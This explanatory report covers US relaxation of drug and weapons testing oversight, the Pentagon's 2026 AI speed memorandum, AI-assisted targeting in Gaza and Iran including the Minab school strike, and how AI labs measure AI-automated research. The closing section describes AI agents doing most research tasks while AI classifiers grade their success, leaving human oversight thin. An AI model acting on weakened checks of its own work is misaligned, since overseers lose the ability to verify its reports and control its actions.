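Congress responded to some of these failures with laws that are still in force. Under a 1998 law, only the president can authorize giving troops an unapproved drug without their consent. A 1983 law created DOT&E, the independent office that oversees operational testing of weapons. Later governments found ways to field medicines and weapons on less evidence without repealing either law, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut DOT&E's civilian staff by about three-quarters.

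### Who can waive a soldier's consent?

In the Gulf War, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could waive consent at the Pentagon's request. The agency later concluded that the Pentagon had not met all the conditions of those waivers, such as giving troops written information about the drugs. In 1997 Congress required the military to tell troops when a drug was unapproved and what side effects it might have. In 1998 it transferred the power to waive consent from the FDA to the president, who had to state in writing that asking for consent was not feasible, against the soldier's own interests, or against national security interests. The Pentagon also had to notify Congress.

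The law makes one elected politician, the president, answerable for granting a waiver, but it does not require better evidence that a drug works. No president is publicly known to have granted a waiver, so the law may have deterred the practice.

The military also came to need waivers less, because the FDA changed how it judges drugs whose effectiveness can't ethically be tested on people. Since 2002 it has been able to approve such a drug if animal studies show that it works and human studies show that it is safe. In February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the FDA used this rule to approve pyridostigmine as protection against one nerve agent, soman. Commanders could then order troops to take it for that purpose without the president's signature.

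### The anthrax vaccine in court

The 1998 law faced its main test over anthrax. That year the Pentagon began a programme to give all troops a vaccine licensed since 1970. The main human evidence for the vaccine came from a 1950s study of mill workers who handled goat hair. Most of the workers who fell ill had caught anthrax through the skin, but the Pentagon feared a weapon that troops would inhale.

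In the study, 379 workers completed the course of vaccine and 414 received a placebo. Two workers in the placebo group developed inhalation anthrax, and none in the vaccinated group did. Even if the vaccine had been useless, there was about a 27 per cent chance that both cases would fall in the placebo group. Experiments on monkeys gave stronger evidence that the vaccine worked.

Several hundred troops refused the injections, and the military punished some of them. Six people sued. In December 2003 a federal judge ruled that the vaccine was still an investigational drug when used against inhaled anthrax, so the Pentagon needed consent or a presidential waiver. Eight days later the FDA declared the vaccine effective against every form of the disease. In October 2004 the judge threw out that declaration because the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment, and again stopped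 compulsory vaccination. The Pentagon obeyed, although the country was at war in Iraq and Afghanistan.

### Emergency use authorization

By then Congress had created another route with the Project BioShield Act of July 2004, which lets the FDA authorise an unapproved product during an emergency, or when officials see a significant potential for one.

| | Ordinary drug approval | Emergency authorization under the 2004 law |
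|---|---|---|
| Evidence of benefit | "Substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials | Reasonable to believe that it "may be effective", on all the evidence available |
| Risk | Safe for its approved use | Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks |
| Alternatives | Need not be lacking | No adequate, approved and available alternative |
| Troops' right to refuse | Commanders can order them to take it | They may refuse, unless the president waives this right |
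| Duration | Indefinite | One year, renewable |

The emergency standard resembles the threshold formula because it compares expected benefit with expected harm and accounts for need. But "may be effective" does not specify a probability, so much depends on how the FDA applies it.

The first use was for the anthrax vaccine. In December 2004, six weeks after the judge's second ruling, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz declared a significant potential for a military emergency involving anthrax. The FDA issued the authorization on 27 January 2005. Nobody had attacked American troops with anthrax. The Pentagon had been citing the same threat since 1998, and the main change since then was that a court had stopped the compulsory programme.

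The Pentagon had regained the use of the vaccine on weaker proof, but troops could now refuse it without punishment, and about half of those offered it did. In December 2005 the FDA completed a new review, this time with public comment, and again found the vaccine effective. The authorization lapsed the next month, and in October 2006 the Pentagon announced that it would again require vaccination for troops at high risk.

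Congress has since loosened the emergency law. In 2013 it removed the one-year limit, which had forced officials to reconsider each emergency regularly. In 2017 some members wanted to let the Pentagon authorise unapproved products itself, but the FDA objected. A compromise left the decision with the FDA but extended the law to more of the dangers troops face.

The Pentagon's main example in that dispute was freeze-dried plasma, a blood product that medics can carry without a refrigerator. French forces had used it for years, while most American units had none. The FDA authorised it for the American military in July 2018. Later that month, doctors published a trial of ordinary thawed plasma in 501 injured patients carried by air ambulance. Within 30 days, 23 per cent of those given plasma on the way had died, compared with 33 per cent of those given standard care. If freeze-dried plasma works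 as well, some people probably died because of the long wait for it.

The Covid-19 pandemic showed how differently the FDA can apply the emergency standard. In March 2020 it authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients on very thin evidence, then withdrew the authorisation in June after a large trial found no benefit. For vaccines, the agency asked for large randomised trials showing at least 50 per cent effectiveness, with a median of two months' follow-up. The Pentagon made Covid vaccination compulsory only in August 2021, after the FDA had fully approved a vaccine, although President Biden could have waived troops' right to refuse months earlier.

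### An independent office for weapons testing

The Senate voted 91 to 5 in 1983 to create DOT&E. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross attributed the vote to the M16's failures in Vietnam and to bad test results for the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The Pentagon did not install a director until 1985. In August 1985, after further tests, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion.

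The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own testing agencies, which usually run the tests. DOT&E approves their test plans for major weapons, watches the tests, and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A major weapon cannot enter full-rate production until its initial operational tests are complete and DOT&E has reported on them.

This rule limits production, but it leaves a large gap because a manufacturer can keep building a weapon at a "low rate" for years, and troops can meanwhile take it into combat. The F-35 fighter did not get approval for full-rate production until March 2024, when Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000.

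### The missile defence exception

In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the military to begin fielding a national missile defence in 2004. Its interceptors, in silos in Alaska and California, are meant to collide with nuclear warheads in space. At the time of the order, prototypes had hit their targets in five of eight tests. These tests used a substitute for the planned booster rocket, and a beacon on the target helped guide the interceptor.

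The Pentagon had already freed the programme from its normal rules for setting requirements. In early 2003 the administration also sought an exemption from the operational testing law. Congress did not grant it, but the law did not stop officials from putting the interceptors on alert, because they treated the interceptors as part of a development programme that had not reached full-rate production.

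Crews lowered the first interceptor into its silo in July 2004. In tests that December and the following February, the interceptor failed to leave its silo, once because of a software setting and once because of a faulty support arm. The fielded type of interceptor first hit a target in September 2006. The first test against a target with the range of an intercontinental missile came in May 2017, and it succeeded. By then the system had hit ten targets in 18 tests.

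The case for fielding it early was reasonable. North Korea was developing long-range missiles, the United States had no other defence against them, and an interceptor that missed would leave a city no worse off than it would be without one. The military also planned to fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each of four interceptors independently has a 10 in 18 chance of hitting, at least one will hit 96 per cent of the time.

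But interceptors of the same design can share a fault. If there is a one in five chance that a common defect makes them all miss, firing more of them cannot raise the chance of success above 80 per cent. The Missile Defense Agency ran this risk when it began installing a newer version before its first interception test, in January 2010. That test failed, as did another in December, when vibration upset the guidance system. The new version did not hit a target until June 2014. A president who believed the 96 per cent figure might also take risks with a nuclear-armed enemy that no president would take without a missile defence. Comparing one city with and without interceptors leaves out that potential harm.

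### The middle tier

The missile defence exception covered only one programme, but in 2015 Congress created a faster route, called the middle tier of acquisition, that any of the armed services can use. Programmes on this route skip much of the usual paperwork. They should either produce a usable prototype within five years, or start production of a proven design within six months and finish fielding it within five years.

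The testing law applies to major defence programmes, and middle-tier programmes do not automatically count as major. DOT&E can add them to its oversight list, and Congress gave it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to add more, according to Military Times (2026). By February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. The services' own agencies may have tested many of the others. However, DOT&E's staff told auditors that the services could use the middle-tier route to avoid operational tests and live-fire tests. In live-fire tests, testers shoot at equipment to see how well it protects its crew.

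### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and no contractors. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), bases the cuts on an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". Hegseth wrote that these functions slowed the delivery of weapons to troops and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. He gave managers seven days to notify the staff who would lose their jobs. The department was also cutting staff who worked on protecting civilians in war.

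DOT&E had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The law requires the office to exist and to report, but does not set its staffing level. Hegseth could therefore order the office to keep its "core statutory function" while removing most of its staff.

A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that the cuts had streamlined some processes but constrained the "depth and breadth" of oversight. The remaining staff had more programmes to follow, some in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. The end of a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They also had less access to the secure rooms they needed for classified work.

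DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. The Army's planned replacement for part of its Black Hawk helicopter fleet is among the programmes that left the list, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Follow Up Letter to the Department of Defense on Weapons Testing*. That aircraft is one of the Army's highest priorities.

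Each person had more to do, even though the list of programmes was shorter. Civilian staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025, or about 3.8 programmes per civilian, up from about 2.5 before the cuts. The workload grew by more than those figures show, because the contractors had also gone. More junior staff also took over the deputy directors' duties alongside their own. The deputy directors had been senior civilians with roughly the standing of a two-star general, which helped them in disputes with the officers who bought weapons.

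Nobody has confirmed that a faulty weapon reached troops because of the cuts. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E maintains that it continued to ensure adequate testing. Much of GAO's evidence of harm comes from interviews with DOT&E's staff, who have an interest in a larger office, though the figures on staff and programmes do not depend on their opinions. A year is also a short time for faults to emerge. With the M16, more than three years passed between the maker's warning about the ammunition and the congressional investigation.

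### The missing reports

By 31 July 2026 DOT&E had removed its annual reports from its public website, including some that had been there for years. A defence official explained that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible, since a program can combine thousands of scattered details faster than any analyst. But it is a better argument for withholding future details than for removing old reports, which foreign governments have had years to copy. On 17 August anyone with the web addresses could still open the files on the department's site, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that reposted them.

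Warren and Norcross argue that the removal breaks the law, which requires an unclassified version of each report with no distribution controls. Secrecy had helped hide the torpedo's faults from the crews who fired it. Public reports also let members of Congress who have no access to classified briefings learn of faults, and give the manufacturer a reason to fix them.

### The AI strategy memorandum

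The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 applied the same preference for speed to AI. Hegseth signed it before the war with Iran began, and cited a race for military AI as the reason to judge risk "as if we were at war".

He wants the newest commercial models in use across the department within 30 days of their public release. In the memorandum, the Department of War makes this a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that needs longer may lose the contract. Thirty days leaves little time for an operational test. Testers could start sooner if companies gave them models before the public release, but the memorandum doesn't provide for that.

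Hegseth's sentence about testing is ambiguous. He tells the department to eliminate "blockers to" a list that includes data sharing, hiring and testing. This could mean removing obstacles to testing, as it does for hiring. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is one of the obstacles. An official in a hurry could use the sentence to justify either faster tests or fewer.

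The memorandum requires the department's AI office to track how quickly projects deploy, how much people use the systems, and how the systems affect missions. The office must also set benchmarks for whether models give "objective" answers, by which Hegseth means free of ideological tuning. The memorandum does not ask for a record of how often the systems are wrong. Officials might count errors under mission impact, and a classified annex might cover them, but managers who read only the public text will see that speed is assessed every month.

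The waiver board described earlier belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also receives the monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects are moving. The same official is therefore responsible for speed and for deciding which rules to waive. DOT&E has no role in the memorandum. The board cannot waive laws, but the testing law may never apply to an AI model that the Pentagon licenses from a company, because such a model is not normally a major weapons programme. Most of the department's rules on testing AI are its own policies, which the board can waive.

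Some uses of AI justify this haste. If a model drafts a contract badly, a lawyer can correct it, so H is small and waiting six months for a test would waste time. But the memorandum sets the same 30-day goal for models that help with battle planning and the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. War may raise the benefit of both uses, but an error in battle planning or the kill chain does far more harm than one in a contract.

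The approach has spread to a later Navy strategy, which repeats the judgment that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The strategy also proposes an "AI War Council" that would approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance. Advance approval could be an improvement if the council uses the time to decide which tests should still be required during a war. Daily users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

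### The case for speed

Hegseth summed up his reasoning in a speech in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the department should accept more failed purchases so that troops would not have to fight with old equipment while they waited for new equipment. The plasma trial suggests that the harm from such delays can be measured in lives lost.

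Two former Pentagon officials made a more careful case for speed five months before the memorandum. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) warned that the department was stuck in endless experiments while China adopted AI quickly. Their main example is a project to help military headquarters combine data from many sources. Its developers worked directly with its future users, and produced a basic working version in 18 months and a global one six months later. Plumb is not a neutral judge of the project, because she once ran the department's AI office, which led it. She and Horowitz want faster adoption of "validated" tools and reject the idea that speed and responsible use are opposed, so their argument supports quick tests but not skipping them.

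Slow tests are also less useful for AI. If a company replaces its model every four months and a test takes six, troops will have stopped using the tested model by the time the results arrive. The Pentagon would do better to run a short set of tests on each new version, with longer tests for the uses that could do the most harm.

Deadly delays often have causes other than testing. In February 2005 Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant trucks, but the Pentagon did not buy such trucks in large numbers until 2007. The request had stalled with officials who set requirements and budgets. Once the Pentagon decided to buy, testers examined the trucks while factories were building them, so having fewer testers would not have brought the trucks to Iraq any sooner. The number of lives lost to the delay is uncertain, because Rohlfs and Sullivan found that these trucks saved few more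 lives than cheaper armoured vehicles.

### What Congress has done since

Congress has acted both to protect weapons testing and to loosen it. Its defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its duties. Lawmakers also ordered a report, due within 60 days, on the effects of the cuts, but the Pentagon had not delivered it by May 2026. Congress has created an "alternative test and evaluation pathway" for new weapons, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. The 2026 act has nearly two dozen provisions on AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that many speed up adoption while others require standards for using AI.

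The bills for fiscal 2027 could change more. The Senate Armed Services Committee would write the department's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with requirements for testing and human judgment, a list of prohibited uses, and a central record of incidents. The waiver board could then no longer set those requirements aside.

The House bill would leave more to the department. It would order a framework for deploying AI models quickly and a programme for reporting AI incidents. It would also have the department update its own policy on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences the use of force, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The new policy would have to cover testing and "rapid revalidation", meaning checking a system again after it changes. Rapid revalidation suits models that change every few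 months, but because these requirements would remain department policy, the board might still be able to waive some of them.

GAO also asked Congress to consider whether DOT&E should have an explicit duty to oversee middle-tier programmes. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the two bills and lists several provisions on testing, but none that would create this duty.

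The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate's version failed to reach the floor in a vote of 50 to 46. According to POGO (2026), the two chambers still had to negotiate a final text as of 18 September, and the Senate might enter those talks with only its committee's draft.

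## Did AI-assisted targeting get less checking in recent wars?

Since 2023 the Israeli and American militaries have used AI to help choose what to bomb in Gaza and Iran. Both say a person approves every target. That approval could mean hours spent reviewing fresh intelligence, or a few seconds spent accepting the AI's recommendation.

### What the systems do

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by 2024 US Central Command was feeding it 179 sources of data. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone pictures. A user confirms the label, compares the weapons within reach and orders the strike from the same screen. A language model, so far Anthropic's Claude, helps users search documents and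 look for patterns. Before the war with Iran, Maven also suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the output of a targeting team that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but it gives no error rates and relies partly on Palantir's documents. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software has improved since then, but nobody has published newer figures.

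### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli military was using a system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it had marked 37,000 people.

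About two weeks into the war, officers checked several hundred of these names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were right. The army then let staff act on Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers also said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

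If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking that the target was a man would have caught few of these mistakes. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender sometimes marked men who had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone. A better check of half an hour per name would have taken 18,500 hours, which 50 officers working 50 hours a week could have finished in under eight weeks.

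The 90 per cent figure may be too high. The officers who checked the sample probably used much of the same intelligence as Lavender, so they could have repeated its mistakes. Abraham's sources also said that the army sometimes lowered the score at which a person counted as a militant. A sample taken at one cut-off gives little evidence of how accurate Lavender was for the people added at a lower one.

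The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. That requirement does not contradict the officers' accounts, since staff could still finish each examination in 20 seconds. The denial about identifying militants is harder to accept, because in 2023 the head of data science in Israel's signals intelligence unit told a conference in Tel Aviv that machine learning had helped the unit find members of Hamas during the fighting of 2021.

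Later reporting supports the claim that Israel lowered its standards. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians. This order would have led to more civilian deaths even if every target had been a militant, so it isn't evidence about AI. The *Washington Post* reported that month that analysts needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction before the war, but only one after it began. If that is accurate, it is the most direct evidence of a lower standard, because it compares the rules for the same system in peace and in war.

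### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That morning, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but people briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that American forces had hit the school by mistake while attacking the naval base next to it.

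The building had once been part of that base, which belongs to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off. They also took down the watchtowers near it, opened three public entrances, and painted the walls blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the Pentagon's list of possible targets, still labelled it military.

An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report, says that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) complains that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target. Each review would have made the label look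 better supported, although nobody had found new evidence for it.

The official database dates from the 1980s and has to be updated by hand. Its replacement is years late. In July, CNN reported that both systems had warned users to update information about Iranian targets before using it. *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a summary of that report by the Turkish news site Harici, says that a senior officer had to approve each target before it went on a strike list. CNN's three sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings to save time. Analysts could not update everything before the attack, so they started with moving targets and those that threatened American forces, and left fixed sites for later. The file on the naval base was more than ten years old.

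This was a sensible order for updating the files, but commanders could have waited to strike the fixed sites until analysts had updated those files too. A mobile missile launcher may fire or disappear within the hour, whereas a building will still be there the next week. Delaying strikes on the targets with the oldest information would therefore have done little harm, and the United States had also chosen the date of the attack.

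Checking the targets would have been feasible. If an analyst needs two hours to compare a site with recent pictures, 50 analysts could check 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week. The New York Times reports that the intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at military commands. At Minab, a satellite picture from December 2025 showed children playing in the schoolyard.

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the time available, so the law already allows for urgency. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis in Just Security, argues that this allowance hardly covers years-old information about a fixed building when ordinary satellite pictures showed that its use had changed.

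### How much checking was there?

American forces hit a target every 86 seconds on average on the first day. That interval doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking each target, because many people worked at once and planners had prepared much of the list in advance. A former official told The Washington Post that legal advisers normally review each proposed target and a three-star commander approves it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that reviewers look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

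A target can pass all these steps even when its label is wrong. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a naval base will correctly conclude from that label that it is a lawful target. Vetting, a separate step, checks the intelligence itself, but it is optional. The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether CENTCOM did this vetting. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

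The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection staff. CENTCOM's team of ten specialists had shrunk to one, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create in 2022, lost about 90 per cent of its staff. Livingstone dates the cuts to February 2026 and Harici to early in Hegseth's term, but both put them before the strike. Wes Bryant, who worked at the centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped its work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He also said the lists were already out of date when he worked there, so a full staff might still have missed this school.

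### People, commanders or software?

In a March article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti blames people, not AI. His sources, who include former military officials, said that the base came from a list the United States had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had failed to notice the school. AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake.

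Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports instead that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The two accounts may describe different steps. Maven could have ranked an old entry, or copied it onto a new list, without having originally found the target.

CNN's report in July moved much of the blame from analysts to senior commanders. If its sources are right, the information was old and the database showed users that it was.

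In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old pictures and too much reliance on AI for the strike on an Iranian primary school. Chinese state broadcaster CCTV relayed the story in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). US officials said some CENTCOM staff had expected Palantir's Maven system to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

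CNN and Bloomberg could both be right. Senior commanders may have dismissed the warnings in the database, while staff who worked mainly in Maven saw no warning there and took its absence as a good sign. That would be an omission error, like those the students made in Skitka's flight simulator.

Suppose 5 per cent of the old targets have changed their use. If Maven flags nine in ten of these and raises no false alarms, about 0.5 per cent of unflagged targets will have changed, or about 5 mistakes in every 1,000. If Maven does not check for such changes, the rate stays at 5 per cent, or about 50 mistakes in every 1,000. Staff who wrongly believe that Maven checks for these changes will expect the lower rate.

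The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that platforms of this kind can flag old data and prompt users to get newer pictures. If so, somebody could have set Maven up to do what the staff expected. Palantir's reply, as CCTV reports it, addresses who was responsible, but not whether Maven had this function or whether CENTCOM had switched it on.

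### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The United States had made a very similar mistake 27 years earlier without AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency and had worked out its location from a street address and old maps. The embassy had moved in 1996, but military databases still showed its former site.

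Other parts of the story also match. An intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread too thin.

AI was therefore not necessary for the mistake in Minab, but it could still have made such mistakes harder to contain. CSIS estimates that Maven allowed the United States to strike ten times as many targets in a day as it could before. Suppose one entry in 1,000 is as badly wrong as the entry for the school. A force that hits 100 targets a day would make such a mistake about once every ten days, and could stop after the first to check the rest of the list. At 1,000 targets a day, it would make about one a day, and might make several before anyone understood the first. The list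 contains the same number of errors either way, but the faster force has less chance to learn from them.

Planners had been preparing targets in Iran for decades, so Maven does not fully explain this pace. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that such harm often came from unchecked assumptions. He said AI that simply copies the military's existing methods can repeat that error faster.

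AI might have prevented the strike if the military had used it differently. Albergotti reports that the military has software that compares old and new satellite pictures, but reviewers normally request it only after noticing something odd. It therefore does little to catch changes that reviewers miss. The military could have run the software on every fixed target. Even if it wrongly flagged one in 20, analysts would have had only about 50 false alarms to check in the first 1,000 targets. Some targeting experts also want targets compared automatically with public maps to catch such changes. Lewis says that militaries seldom ask for features that protect civilians, so companies do not build them.

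### The missing inquiry

The two strikes had very different aftermaths. Tenet publicly explained the Belgrade mistake within eleven weeks. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the military finished two quick damage assessments within a week of Minab, but by early July had not ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts go through all the relevant intelligence. Cohen adds that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's witnesses had said. Officers still planning strikes on Iran could have used that information.

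One of Cohen's sources thought the Pentagon was trying to limit the damage to its reputation. The year before, a third-stage review by the DIA had contradicted President Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job. But a US official told Cohen that an independent inquiry had replaced the third stage because the initial review showed the strike needed a thorough investigation by someone outside CENTCOM.

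The investigating officer gave CENTCOM a report in April. The US official told Cohen that the report was then delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), published in October, described a plan to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. In 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul.

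### What is still unknown

Satellite pictures, video and accounts from US officials leave little doubt that an American missile hit the school, and that an old label had led the military to treat it as part of the base. The evidence that commanders knowingly skipped a check is weaker, because it comes from CNN's three unnamed sources. Those sources describe general warnings about old information, not a warning that this building was a school. No public evidence shows whether CENTCOM vetted the target, or what Maven displayed about the age of the entry. Hegseth called for speed in his January memorandum on AI, but none of these reports links the memorandum to the decisions about Minab.

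It is also unclear whether checking declined across the whole campaign. Researchers would need to know what share of targets a person checked against recent intelligence before the strike, both in this campaign and in earlier wars. Neither the American nor the Israeli military has published such a figure. The Pentagon's report could explain what happened to one database entry, but American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

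## How much AI research is already done by AI, and how is it checked?

Unlike the American and Israeli militaries, the leading AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much work they give to AI and how much of it people check. But the companies mostly take these measurements themselves, often using AI.

### Which steps do companies delegate?

The research group Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated how far current AI automates each one. It sorts the tasks into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building the code and data, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, applies these phases to the company's own work.

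OpenAI classified everything its coding agents had written by phase of work. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor.) In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were writing more in every category, especially technical help and reports on training runs in progress. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

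The small share for planning doesn't prove that people make most of the decisions, because choosing an experiment may take one sentence and programming it thousands of lines. The Decoder reports that in June Anthropic put the human share of decisions about direction below 10 percent. People could still be making the most important decisions, since a project has many small choices and only a few large ones. But small choices, such as which failed run to leave out, affect the evidence people see when they make the large ones.

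Some research jobs given to AI involve several steps. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves.

### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

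AI agents' success rate depends heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

These differences make the trend harder to interpret, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79 per cent on monitoring tasks and 25 per cent on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10 to 40 per cent of their tasks and coding makes up the rest, their overall success rate rises from 30 to 47 per cent, even though they have not improved at either kind of task.

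OpenAI explained in September that up to July it had used an AI classifier to judge whether each session succeeded, and had left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. The success rates therefore cover only work whose result could be established, which may be the easier part of research to delegate. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed a human to intervene at least once, so OpenAI's November figures, which are for unassisted work, use a stricter standard.

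A classifier's mistakes also distort the measured success rate. If it passes 90 per cent of successful sessions and 20 per cent of failed ones, a measured rate of 46 per cent means a true rate of about 37 per cent.

OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

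### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. This share is weighted by human working time and covers work in which Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. It had been under 1 per cent in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone, but it collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent.

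To calculate the share, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether those ratings are too high or too low. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

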